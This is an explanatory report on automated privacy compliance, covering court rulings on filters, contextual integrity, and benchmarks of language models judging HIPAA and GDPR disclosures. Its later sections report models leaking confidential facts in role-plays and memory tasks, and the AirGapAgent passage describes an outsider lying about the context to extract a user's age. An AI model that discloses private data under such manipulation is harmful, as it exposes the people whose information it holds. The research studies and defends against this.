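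In *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, Weber accepts that perfectly predictable, algorithmic law would be more efficient in a narrow sense but argues that it would undermine the rule of law. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther questions the related hope of controlling people so completely that nobody breaks the law. Even if a hospital doesn't accept the whole theory, it can see a practical problem. If software makes a forbidden disclosure impossible, a nurse who is sure that an emergency justifies it can't make the disclosure and defend it later.

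### Courts on filters

The leading judgment on filters and context is a copyright case. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms such as YouTube liable for users' infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. Whether an upload is legal can depend on more than the file. A film clip may infringe copyright in one video but be lawful quotation or parody in another, and the whole film is lawful if its owner uploads it.

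Poland asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) to annul the central obligations. It argued, as IPPT's *CJEU* records, that algorithms would decide what was unlawful and block it before anyone had seen it, and would risk blocking lawful material too. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that the obligation limits users' freedom of expression. According to the EFF, a US digital rights group, the Court also accepted that platforms would in practice have to use automatic filters.

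The Court nevertheless upheld the provision because of its safeguards. The directive doesn't allow platforms to block lawful uploads when they block unlawful ones. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would therefore be incompatible with freedom of expression. Rightsholders have to supply the relevant information, and a platform doesn't have to block an upload if that would require an independent legal assessment. Users can complain, and a person must review the decision. Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022) credits the Court with saving Article 17 by reading it this way. The Court didn't specify what error rate would be adequate, so the test for filters is itself a standard.

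In 2019, the Court had made a similar distinction in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook. A national court may order a platform to remove posts equivalent to one the court has found unlawful, as long as the platform doesn't have to assess the differences itself. The judge considers the context once, and software then looks for other posts with the same message.

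In *Lenz v. Universal*, a US federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before demanding a video's removal. Its 2015 opinion suggested that computer algorithms could be a good-faith way to do this for large amounts of material, but the court deleted that passage when it amended the opinion in 2016.

The reasoning in the Polish case applies only partly to privacy. The Court's concern about filters that catch lawful material carries over, as does its insistence that someone other than the platform supply the facts that the file lacks. But the case concerned a legal duty to filter public speech, whereas a clinic that screens its own mail restricts only its own communications. The defaults also differ, because HIPAA forbids a disclosure unless some provision permits or requires it. Finally, a platform can restore a wrongly blocked parody the next day, but a clinic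 can't undo the disclosure of an HIV result to an employer.

The Court has been stricter about sensitive personal data. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court held that the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The operator must then check whether the advertiser is the person whose data the advertisement contains. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another exception in the GDPR applies.

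A content-based classifier can do much of the first step, because it can recognise an offer of sexual services from the words. It can't do the second, because the woman could have posted an identical advertisement about herself. In copyright, a platform generally has to let an upload through when only an independent legal assessment could show that it is unlawful. But with sensitive data, the advertisement stays offline until someone has established identity or consent.

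### Contextual integrity as a legal test

Lawmakers could require every flow of information to respect the norms of its setting. The Obama White House proposed something like this in 2012, in a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights that never became law. One of its seven principles was that companies should use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provided it.

Companies and privacy campaigners both welcomed the principle of respect for context, but Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, suspected that they meant different things by it. She calls context "a mercilessly ambiguous term" and separates four readings: a technical platform, an industry, a company's business model, and a social domain such as health care or education. On the business-model reading, an advertising company's own practices define the context, so almost anything it does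 is consistent with it. Nissenbaum argues for the social domain, but says she aims more to justify policy than to state explicit rules.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) is the most sustained attack on contextual integrity as law. Diamantis doesn't dispute that the theory can give attractive results, but argues that neutral judges applying it to disputes between technology companies and individuals would side with the companies more and more often.

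The first part of the argument is that the test is too open-ended. A judge has to identify the social context, find its norms, and decide whether values such as freedom, security, efficiency and democracy justify a departure from those norms, with no ranking among the values. The parties can dispute even the context. Nissenbaum compares a search engine to a public library, where borrowing records are confidential. Google could reply that its users are customers. It could also accept the comparison and point out that libraries ask for identification, as Diamantis discovered when getting a library card for a child. By that reasoning, Google could demand a driver's licence before every search. Well-funded lawyers are good at finding such arguments, so a vague test favours parties that can pay for those lawyers.

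Diamantis adds that mistakes would accumulate in companies' favor. A company that loses can alter its practice slightly and try again. If a judge wrongly allows the practice, people get used to it, and it becomes the norm in the next case. If judges wrongly allow a forbidden practice 10% of the time, a company that tries ten variants before ten judges has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Earlier rulings would not restrain the company much, because a decision about one social setting has little value as a precedent for another.

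This calculation assumes that judges decide independently and that a victory is permanent, but legislatures can undo a bad norm. Diamantis concedes that every rival theory may be worse, including the consent-based approach, under which companies get permission through terms that nobody reads. The criticism applies mainly to new settings such as search engines, where a judge has to find the norm as well as apply it. In a clinic, HIPAA has already set many of the norms, and a hospital can use the five parameters as a checklist of the facts that a decision may need, without programming its software to weigh democracy against efficiency.

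The point about shifting norms does apply to software, though. A developer might train a model on a hospital's past disclosures to learn which flows are normal there. If the staff have been sending insurers whole records for years, the model will learn to classify that as appropriate, and each disclosure it approves will make the practice look more normal in the next round of training.

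## Language models as judges of a described disclosure

A hospital that uses the five parameters as a checklist can also give the completed checklist to a language model and ask whether the disclosure is lawful. The model is then a context-informed judge. The error floor for identical texts does not apply, because the checklist for a referral differs from the one for a letter to an employer, even if both documents contain the Lopez sentence.

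Researchers usually test such judges on short accounts of a disclosure, sometimes with the parameters listed separately. An invented case might read:

> Maria Lopez had been taking long breaks at work, and her employer telephoned the clinic where she was a patient. The receptionist looked up her latest blood test, an HbA1c, and read out the result. The purpose was to assess her fitness for work, and she had not consented.

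The model has to answer "permitted", "prohibited" or, if the law in question doesn't govern the disclosure, "not applicable". Here the right answer under HIPAA is "prohibited". If the list recorded a valid authorization covering the result, the right answer would be "permitted". The model can't check whether a signed authorization exists, so these tests measure how well it applies the law to facts established by someone else.

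### Where the cases come from

For *GOLDCOIN*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) collected real HIPAA cases from Harvard Law School's digital archive of US court decisions. GPT-4 summarised the facts of each case and the court's conclusion. Two people who had studied privacy law then corrected the summaries, deleted the court's analysis and dropped cases that didn't involve a transfer of information. This left 107 cases, to which the researchers added 107 privacy cases that HIPAA doesn't govern.

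That was too few to train on, so they had GPT-4 write a fictional case for each of the 269 HIPAA provisions it had classed as permitting a disclosure and the 40 it had classed as forbidding one. They trained four small models on these fictional cases. The best model correctly judged whether HIPAA applied in 99.5% of the 214 real cases. Deciding whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure was much harder, and no model got more than 80% of the 107 cases right.

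One of the four, Llama2-13B, reached the right verdict in 82 of the 107 cases but named the right provision in only 57. At least 25 of its correct verdicts therefore cited the wrong provision. A hospital would struggle to justify such a decision to a patient or a regulator, even though the test counted it as correct.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that reuses these court cases and the HIPAA provisions from Privacy Checklist. Privacy Checklist, a 2024 system, organises the rule as a tree and retrieves the provisions that may bear on a case. Its version of HIPAA has 230 positive norms and 31 negative ones, compared with GoldCoin's 269 and 40, so the number of norms depends on how someone divides the text.

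| Law | Source of the cases | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | US court decisions | 87 | 20 | 107 |
| GDPR | Enforcement cases; company privacy policies and synthetic stories | 675 | 2,462 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | Stories that GPT-4o wrote from an online questionnaire | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 |

The HIPAA row uses Thornton and colleagues' count of 20 prohibited cases, because the benchmark's own label counts add up to 211 instead of 214. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, came into force in August 2024, and there were no decided cases to collect. The benchmark also has 70 cases involving many different US laws from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

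The GDPR cases are a seriously flawed test of legal judgment because all the prohibited ones come from real disputes, while the permitted ones come from privacy policies and invented stories. A model could score well by detecting whether an account reads like a complaint or like a company describing its own practices. A classifier trained on these cases might learn this difference without learning anything about lawful processing.

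### Results by law

Li and colleagues gave each model only the account, without the parameters or the text of the law, and asked for a verdict. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the six models.

| Model | HIPAA | GDPR | AI Act | ACLU cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 72.3% | 49.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 85.3% | 61.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 69.6% |
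| QwQ-32B | 70.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3% | 90.7% | 72.9% | 65.2% |

The models did best on the GDPR, but more than three quarters of the GDPR cases are prohibited, so answering "prohibited" every time would beat Mistral-7B. On the AI Act, Mistral-7B recognised 99.9% of the cases that the Act doesn't cover but only 0.5% of the ones it permits. Confusing the two is less serious for a filter than it looks from the score, because the Act gives no reason to block either kind of case.

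Asking a model to reason step by step before answering had erratic effects. It raised QwQ-32B's HIPAA score from 70% to 88% but cut DeepSeek-R1's GDPR score from 91% to 48%. The researchers marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it, so some of that drop may reflect formatting rather than bad legal reasoning.

The models were fairly good at identifying the sender, recipient and other parameters of a disclosure. On multiple-choice questions, they averaged about 90% when the wrong options were obviously wrong and about 60% when they were close to the right one. Finding the relevant law was less reliable. A keyword search for provisions raised the HIPAA scores of all three small models tested with it but lowered their GDPR scores.

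These small models did best when the researchers gave them both the annotated parameters and the applicable provisions. This suggests that a hospital should look up the relevant provisions itself rather than leave the search to the model. But the result probably overstates the benefit, because the applicable provision in a prohibited case is often the one that was violated, so giving it to the model nearly gives it the answer.

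### Rare violations and high accuracy

Thornton and colleagues' seven model configurations did badly at writing access lists for a fictional clinic, but the study also tested them as judges of the 214 HIPAA cases. Each configuration judged every case once. It was given the five parameters and the narrative, without the court's conclusion or the provisions the court relied on.

GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, judging 188 of the 214 cases correctly (87.8%). But of the 20 disclosures that HIPAA prohibits, it labelled 11 as permitted. These errors lower the overall score only slightly because the other 194 cases involve no violation. Two crude strategies make the problem clearer. Both assume a judge that can always recognise whether HIPAA applies, which GoldCoin's best model could do almost perfectly.

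| Judge | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Prohibited disclosures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 188 | 87.8% | 9 at most |
| Permits everything under HIPAA | 194 | 90.7% | 0 |
| Prohibits everything under HIPAA | 127 | 59.3% | 20 |

The judge in the second row never finds a violation and still has the highest accuracy. A fairer measure is the average of the accuracies for each of the three labels. Both crude judges then score 66.7%, because each gets two labels completely right and the third completely wrong.

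Whether GPT-5.4-mini is better for a clinic than blocking every disclosure depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a is again the harm from an over-block and b the harm from a wrongful release, the model's 11 wrongful releases do 11b of harm, while prohibiting everything under HIPAA does 87a. On these cases, the model is better only if a wrongful release is less than about eight times as bad as an over-block. It would compare more favourably on a clinic's ordinary mail, where a much larger share of disclosures is lawful and blocking them all would do more harm.

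Twenty cases are also too few for a precise estimate. With 11 wrongful releases out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 34% to 74%. The models' training data may include some of the original decisions, since they are public and date from 2020 or earlier. If so, the models would do worse on a new dispute than they did on these.

### Splitting a regulation into questions

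Asking for a single verdict lets a model skip provisions or quietly assume missing facts. ContextLens, the system that Li and colleagues used to look for gaps in GDPR cases, breaks the decision into smaller ones. For the GDPR, it works as follows:

1. The researchers sort the provisions into four groups: scope, special conditions, common provisions and general principles. GPT-4o proposes a sorting and people check it.
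2. The model receives the case with one set of provisions at a time. For each provision it answers "yes", "no" or "not sure".
3. A fixed program combines the answers within each group. One basis for applying the GDPR is enough to bring a case within its scope, for instance, but the case must comply with all the general principles.
4. If the groups disagree, the program follows an order of precedence. Scope comes first, followed by special conditions, common provisions and general principles.
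5. If the program finds nothing that permits the processing, the result is "prohibited".

The special conditions include the rules on children's consent, health data, employment and data transfers to other countries. The common provisions include the six lawful bases in Article 6 and people's rights over their data. The model never gives an overall verdict, so a reviewer can see which answer led to the result and which were "not sure".

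The program's order of precedence also relies on a disputed reading of the law. Li and colleagues treat Article 9, on health data and other sensitive data, as an exception that overrides Article 6. They acknowledge that other scholars think an organisation must satisfy both. Under that reading, a Madrid clinic that met a condition in Article 9 would still need a lawful basis under Article 6, and a program that skipped this check could approve unlawful processing of Maria Lopez's results.

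They tested the method on 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act cases from PrivaCI-Bench. In the table, "Direct" means the model chose a verdict itself.

| Model | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9% | 88.9% | 58.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 91.9% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 89.3% | 75.3% | 87.5% |
| o3-mini | 88.7% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
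| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4% | 80.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 74.8% | 86.3% |

The large gains on the AI Act are less impressive than they look. To build PrivaCI-Bench, the researchers listed the possible sequences of answers to an online compliance questionnaire, and GPT-4o wrote a story to fit each one. ContextLens has the model answer questions from the same questionnaire and follows the same paths to a result. The test therefore measures whether a model can recover the answers GPT-4o was given. In a real case, a company's lawyers might dispute those answers or find that the questionnaire leaves out something important.

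The GDPR cases don't have this problem, and of the models in the table, the method helped only Llama-3.1-8B on them. The four models that reason at length before answering (the last four rows) all got worse, with DeepSeek-R1 losing almost ten percentage points. These models tended to find more uncertainties. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked over 40% more provisions as unclear than GPT-4o-mini did.

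The default verdict of "prohibited" explains only part of the loss. Excluding cases where the model found no ground for either verdict raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 83.2% and Gemini's from 83.1% to 85.1%. Li and colleagues also found long, indecisive reasoning about individual provisions. These results don't support the idea that breaking a legal question into parts makes a capable model more accurate, though it can make the answer easier to inspect.

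As with the GDPR cases, almost every AI Act case lacked at least one relevant fact. Two graduate students with legal training agreed almost completely with each model about which facts were missing. Yet on the GDPR the three models agreed only weakly with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.21, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). The students judged whether each gap was plausible, and a three-sentence account has a great many plausible gaps. It would be more useful for a clinic to know only which missing facts would change the verdict, which is closer to what Garg and colleagues' `reduce` algorithm leaves for a reviewer.

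### Training better judges

Training on compliance cases can bring a small model up to the level of a much larger one. ContextReasoner trained a model on PrivaCI-Bench's training cases, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In Li and colleagues' ContextLens tests, the model's average accuracy on the GDPR and the AI Act rose from 78.9% to 88.0% after the first stage and to 88.3% after the second. The second gain was three more correct GDPR cases out of 628, so nearly all the improvement came from the worked examples. The training and test cases also share the benchmark's patterns, including the difference in style between complaints and privacy policies.

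Other researchers train models to write a message that includes what the task needs and leaves out the rest. This is closer to the minimum-necessary problem than to a verdict on a finished disclosure. One method, called CI-RL, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

r = (needed facts included / all needed facts) − (other private facts included / all other private facts)

Suppose a task needs four facts from a record that also contains five unneeded ones. A message with three needed facts and one unneeded fact scores 3/4 − 1/5 = 0.55. A message with all four needed facts and two unneeded ones scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. The second message gets the higher reward even though it leaks more, because a single score lets usefulness offset a leak.

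*It Takes Two* (2026) proposes a way to keep the two aims separate. The model first explains why each fact should stay in or be left out. It then serves as its own teacher in two versions, one that has read the reasons for including facts and one that has read the reasons for leaving them out. This is called self-distillation. If π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two teachers give to each possible next word, training moves the model towards a distribution proportional to

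π₁^λ · π₂^(1−λ)

where λ sets the balance between them and is normally 0.5. A word needs reasonable support from both teachers to remain likely. If there were only two possible next words, and the teachers gave the one that reveals a diagnosis probabilities of 50% and 2%, the combined probability would be about 12.5%. A simple average would be 26%.

The table shows results for one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The last column comes from PrivacyLens, the benchmark that tests agents as they carry out tasks.

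| Training | Kept the needed facts | Left out the others | Did both | Agent tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 58.1% | 36.2% | 56.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (CI-RL) | 63.0% | 69.0% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| Self-distillation | 64.1% | 85.2% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

Self-distillation was clearly better at leaving facts out, with little loss of usefulness. The benefit was smaller when the model acted as an agent in unfamiliar situations, where it still leaked facts in almost half of the tasks. The training data was synthetic and, unlike a clinic's records, already stated which facts belonged in each message.

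### When a model knows better than it acts

Wang and colleagues, who found that small models' internal activations separate appropriate information flows from inappropriate ones, also tested how the models behave. In one scenario, the model plays someone whose friend has confided in them about an eating disorder, and a colleague at lunch asks what is wrong with the friend. Llama-3.1-8B revealed private information in 42.5% of 200 such role-plays. On another set of 270 scenarios about shared secrets, the four models leaked private information in 24% to 39% of scenarios.

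The information type, the recipient and the transmission principle occupied separate parts of the models' internal representations. Wang and colleagues therefore added a direction for each to a model's activations while it wrote its answer. On prohibited practices from PrivaCI-Bench, leaks fell from 18% to zero for Llama-3.1 and from 10.7% to 0.7% for Mistral, but only from 22.5% to 19.3% for Llama-2. On the shared secrets, the same adjustment raised Llama-2's leaks from 24% to 43%.

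The PrivaCI-Bench result is also limited because all the practices in that test were prohibited, so a model that refused to disclose anything would have scored perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that steering in all three directions can lower the general quality of a model's answers. Before using the adjusted model for patient requests, a hospital would need to know how many lawful disclosures the model refused.

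A clinic uses a model as a judge when it asks "May I send this to her employer?" and as an agent when it tells the model to answer the employer's email. A model that judges disclosures well may still make improper ones when it writes the reply, so it makes sense to run the judgment as a separate step before anything goes out.

Memory adds a further difficulty, because an assistant that remembers a user's diabetes, salary and divorce has to decide in every new task which of these it may mention. In the CIMemories benchmark, such facts accumulate, and each may be appropriate to mention in one task but not in another. *It Takes Two* reports the share of facts that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had leaked in at least one unsuitable task after 48 tasks: about 26% without additional training, 21% after CI-RL and under 5% after self-distillation.

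Small failure rates add up quickly over repeated tasks. If leaks were independent, a rate of 0.63% per task would expose 26% of the facts within 48 tasks (1 − 0.9937⁴⁸). To keep that total to 5%, the assistant could leak a given fact in only about one in 900 tasks where sharing it would be inappropriate. An accuracy of 99% per decision would therefore be far too low for an assistant that someone uses every day.

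All these figures on training, behaviour and memory come from small open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. But Thornton and colleagues cite a benchmark of workplace agents in which larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem. Some of the problem may therefore persist as models improve, particularly where an agent can access records its task doesn't require.

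### Is this contextual integrity?

Most of this research is presented as an application of contextual integrity, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that it usually isn't one. They require such work to adopt Nissenbaum's definition of privacy, rely on social norms as she does, and use her five parameters. They also require that people assess whether the norms themselves are legitimate. They compared nine studies of language models with these four requirements, and GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist met only the requirement to use the five parameters.

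They mainly criticize those two systems for treating a statute as if it were a privacy norm. Taking a stranger's photograph on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. None of the nine studies assessed whether the norms it used were legitimate. That requires asking who gains and loses from a flow and whether the flow serves the purposes of its social setting, which a model doesn't learn by reproducing HIPAA verdicts.

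The objection is about what a verdict means and doesn't make the verdict wrong, so builders who want legal compliance have a good answer to it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu largely concede this. They accept that the five parameters can be useful for checking compliance, provided that researchers don't claim to have preserved privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. A hospital that asks whether HIPAA permits a disclosure needs to know what the law permits, even if its ethics committee would prefer a different law.

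PrivaCI-Bench makes the stronger claim that legal norms can serve as a minimum baseline for privacy protection. This is only partly right, because some laws require disclosures that many people would consider inappropriate, such as doctors' reports of certain diseases. A language model that judged disclosures by popular expectations would block those reports, and the doctor would break the law.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question, and often prefer an option because of its position in a list. This objection applies equally to compliance tests. The direct prompt in the ContextLens tests always offers "prohibited" first, which is the right answer for most of the GDPR cases. A model with a slight preference for the first option would therefore score higher without understanding the GDPR any better. Changing the order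 of the options would be an easy way to check for this.

### Three reasons for a wrong verdict

A disagreement between a model and a benchmark can have different causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | A user accepts ChatGPT's terms, but the account doesn't give the user's age | Add the fact and ask again |
| Wrong legal reasoning | A model approves a doctor's website that has no privacy policy | Give the model the relevant provision and check its reasons |
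| A disputed label | A benchmark approves Microsoft's update to its privacy policy | Ask several lawyers to decide without seeing the label |

The second example comes from DeepSeek-R1's answers in the ContextLens tests. In the account, the website's users receive no information about how the doctor handles their data. DeepSeek-R1 identified this, but still answered "yes" to contract as a lawful basis because the processing might be necessary for one. The program then returned "permitted". Together, the model and the program gave a possible lawful basis more weight than a clear failure to inform people. A longer description wouldn't have helped, because the account already included the decisive fact.

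In the Microsoft case, the company told users about changes to its policy, and the benchmark labels this "permitted". Gemini 2.5 Flash's output distinguished telling people about a change from obtaining their consent, and cited too little information to confirm any other lawful basis. The program returned "prohibited", which counted as an error. Li and colleagues concede that the case may be prohibited. The label seems to depend on assumptions about the contract and the processing that are not in the account.

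Errors of this kind make small differences in accuracy less conclusive. When three of PrivaCI-Bench's researchers checked 30 GDPR cases, they agreed with 96.7% of the labels on average, or all but about one. At that rate, about 21 of the 628 test cases would have disputed labels. GPT-4o-mini got only two more of the 628 cases right when it answered directly than when it used ContextLens. The three researchers had also helped build the benchmark, and lawyers who hadn't seen the labels might have disputed more of them.

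Labeling mistakes most affect the results for prohibited cases, because there are few of them. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly permitted 11 of 20 prohibited HIPAA disclosures, or 55%. If lawyers decided that two of those 11 were lawful, the rate would fall to 50% (9 of 18). If they instead found five more violations among the disclosures counted as correctly permitted, it would rise to 64% (16 of 25). A hospital that builds its own test should therefore have lawyers settle the labels before it compares models, and include enough unlawful disclosures to measure how many the judge misses.

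## Designs that combine classifiers with recorded context

The models in these tests read accounts that already stated who was sending what to whom, and why. Outgoing mail doesn't come with such an account, so a working system has to put one together for each message, usually within seconds, from the message itself and the clinic's records.

### One message through the system

Suppose a clerk at the clinic types the Lopez sentence into an email to the company that employs Maria Lopez. A combined system could handle it like this:

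1. A content-based classifier tags the email as a laboratory result about someone called Maria Lopez.
2. Identity records match the name to one patient and the address to one organisation.
3. Care-relationship records show whether that organisation treats or insures her.
4. Consent records show whether she has signed an authorization that covers the result and is still valid.
5. A policy gate applies the clinic's rules to these facts and permits the email, refuses it or returns "unknown".
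6. A person decides the unknown cases, and a log stores every decision with the facts behind it.

Here the company neither treats nor insures her. If the consent records are complete and contain no authorization, the gate blocks the flow. If no one has scanned this morning's forms yet, the gate returns "unknown" and a colleague checks them by hand.

| Part | What it must get right | What an error leads to |
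|---|---|---|
| Classifier | That the email contains health information, and about whom | The email leaves unchecked |
| Identity records | Which Maria Lopez, and who reads mail at that address | The gate looks up the wrong patient's doctor and forms |
| Care-relationship records | Who treats and insures her today | A former doctor keeps receiving results |
| Consent records | Scope, expiry and revocation | The gate relies on a dead form or overlooks a live one |
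| Gate | The law's conditions and exceptions | The same mistake in every similar email |
| Reviewer | The one fact still open | A single wrong decision |
| Log | The facts as they stood at the time | An auditor can't tell a bad rule from a bad record |

The purpose is the weakest input. Usually the clerk picks it from a list, and none of the records can fully confirm it.

### Ten thousand messages

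Suppose the clinic sends 10,000 messages, of which 2,000 contain health information. The classifier detects 97% of those, so it sends 1,940 to the gate and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 8,000, which adds 160 and brings the gate's total to 2,100. If the gate resolves 90% of these, people review the remaining 210.

| Detected | False alarms | Unknown at the gate | Escape the gate | Reach the gate | People review |
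|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 10% | 60 | 2,100 | 210 |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 200 | 1,960 | 196 |
| 99% | 2% | 10% | 20 | 2,140 | 214 |
| 99% | 10% | 10% | 20 | 2,780 | 278 |
| 97% | 2% | 5% | 60 | 2,100 | 105 |
| 97% | 2% | 30% | 60 | 2,100 | 630 |

The reviewers' workload depends much more on the share of messages whose context is unknown than on how good the detection is. That share depends mostly on how complete the clinic's records are. At four minutes a message, 210 reviews take 14 hours and 630 take 42 hours.

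A false alarm only triggers a check, so the operator can set the threshold τ low. But a false alarm may not concern any patient, in which case the gate has nobody to look up. If the gate returned "unknown" for half the false alarms in the fourth row, people would review 598 messages instead of 278.

An escaped message may be lawful. If 3% of messages with health information are unlawful, about two of the 60 escapes are wrongful releases. If bad records cause the gate to decide wrongly in 1% of the 1,890 cases it settles, it makes about 19 errors, some releases and some over-blocks. A clinic in this position should spend its next dollar on improving its records. The comparison could change if escaped messages are more likely than average to be unlawful. This is plausible, because a gossipy note about "the lady at number 12" is both hard to detect and unlikely to be lawful.

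### Keeping extraction apart from the rules

Commercial filters often mix two jobs in a single rule: recognising a piece of sensitive information, and deciding who may send it. Shvartzshnaider, Pavlinovic and colleagues (2017), in *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems*, separated them. (DLP is data leakage prevention, the trade's name for software that stops sensitive data from leaving an organisation.) In their design, an extractor turns each email into flows, each with a sender, a recipient, a subject and a type of information. A checker then looks for a rule that allows the flow, and refuses it if there is none. One of their rules lets a professor tell students their own grades:

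allowed(class, S, R, Q, grade) if inrole(class, S, professor) ∧ inrole(class, R, student) ∧ Q = R

The checker's input shows that the email contains a grade but not which grade, so the server that enforces the policy doesn't have to hold the sensitive values.

Separate rules are also easier to test before anyone depends on them. The researchers wrote 15 rules from a university's summary of FERPA, the US law on student records, and listed ten properties the rules should have. They then used a theorem prover to check the rules against those properties. The rules blocked all three of the flows that the researchers had thought too obvious to write down. (Their example of such a flow is a student sending herself her own data.) After they added three rules, the prover found that, in an emergency, parents could see a student's confidential information but not the less sensitive entries in the student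 directory. The people who wrote the summary said they had taken access to the directory entries for granted. The 18 rules passed in the third round. A prover can only test properties that somebody has thought of, but a clinic could well find a similar gap in its own rules this way.

Checking flows against the rules is fast enough to be practical. For a company setting, the researchers wrote 43 rules and ran them on 218,070 flows simulated from the email archive of Enron, the failed energy company. Each check took about 0.9 milliseconds.

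The researchers also extracted 592 flows from real Enron emails by searching for keywords such as "password". The checker rejected 39, of which two were harmless messages about bank accounts. The researchers inspected 200 of the flows it allowed and found one it should have rejected, in which a vice president had sent a senior colleague's contact details to junior staff. All three mistakes came from the extractor, which assumed that employees were writing about themselves. A current language model would probably avoid most such errors. However, the test couldn't reveal bad rules, because the researchers measured errors against rules they had written themselves.

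Rules can come from a survey instead of a handbook. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) derived theirs from a survey in which more than 450 people judged information flows at a university. A clinic could use a survey for matters that HIPAA leaves open, such as how much to say in a voicemail reminder, but not as a replacement for HIPAA.

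### When an attribute is missing

VACCINE blocks anything it can't match to a rule. A more selective approach is to work out whether the missing fact matters, as Garg and colleagues' `reduce` does for audit logs. *Privacy as Permissible Operations* (Dhakar, Sinha and Sural, 2026) does this for the consent provisions of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It writes them as attribute-based access control rules, which decide requests based on properties of the people, the data, the action and the circumstances. The paper's program, APLiance, checks the privacy policies on companies' websites rather than live messages, but a gate could use the same method.

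A language model reads some attributes from the policy, such as whether it explains how to complain. Rules derive others from those, such as whether the consent notice is complete. The rest are unknown, because no website can reveal whether a given user has withdrawn consent. APLiance tries every possible value of the unknown attributes and accepts the processing only if the rules permit it for all of them. For instance, a company may continue processing data for a reasonable time after a user withdraws consent. If nobody knows whether that time has passed, the rules permit the processing under one value and deny it under the other, so APLiance doesn't accept it.

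For live mail, that test would refuse every disclosure that depends on consent until someone looked up the consent form, because the patient might not have signed it. A clinic could instead use the same calculation to sort its messages. If every possible value of the missing attribute leads to the same result, the gate can act on that result. Otherwise, it sends the message to a person and marks the missing attribute.

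Dhakar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to extract 16 attributes from each of 25 real policies. It got 94.5% of the 400 answers right, but only 64% on whether consent was unambiguous and 76% on whether users could withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Both questions apply standards that readers can interpret differently. No policy met all the Act's conditions. When the researchers set aside three conditions that hardly any company met, such as notices in every language listed in India's constitution, three policies passed. When they also set aside the two conditions that the model read least accurately, 20 passed, so the remaining verdict for 17 of the 25 companies depended on those two conditions.

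### Limiting what a model receives

A gate on outgoing mail acts just before a message is sent. When an AI assistant writes the message, the clinic can also step in earlier by choosing what the assistant can read.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, designed to resist outsiders who lie about the context. In one example, an assistant is booking a restaurant table, and the restaurant claims that aliens will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age. An assistant that judges disclosures by context can be fooled by this, because the disclosure would be reasonable in the invented context.

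Their design uses two language models. A minimizer M reads the user's task t and personal data U, and selects the data that the task needs. The assistant A receives only this selection and the outsider's question q:

answer = A(q, t, M(t, U))

The question never reaches the minimizer, so a liar can extract at most what the minimizer already selected. If a doctor has a good reason to ask for something else, the request goes back to the user, who can approve it.

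The researchers invented 20 people with 26 personal facts each, and eight tasks, such as a job interview or a doctor's appointment. The table gives results for the easier part of the test, which uses 20 of the 26 facts and six of the eight tasks.

| Model | Needed facts shared | Private facts withheld | Private facts withheld under manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
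| Gemini Ultra with minimizer | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 74.1% | 95.7% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Pro with minimizer | 65.5% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 with minimizer | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1% | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| Mistral Large with minimizer | 83.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

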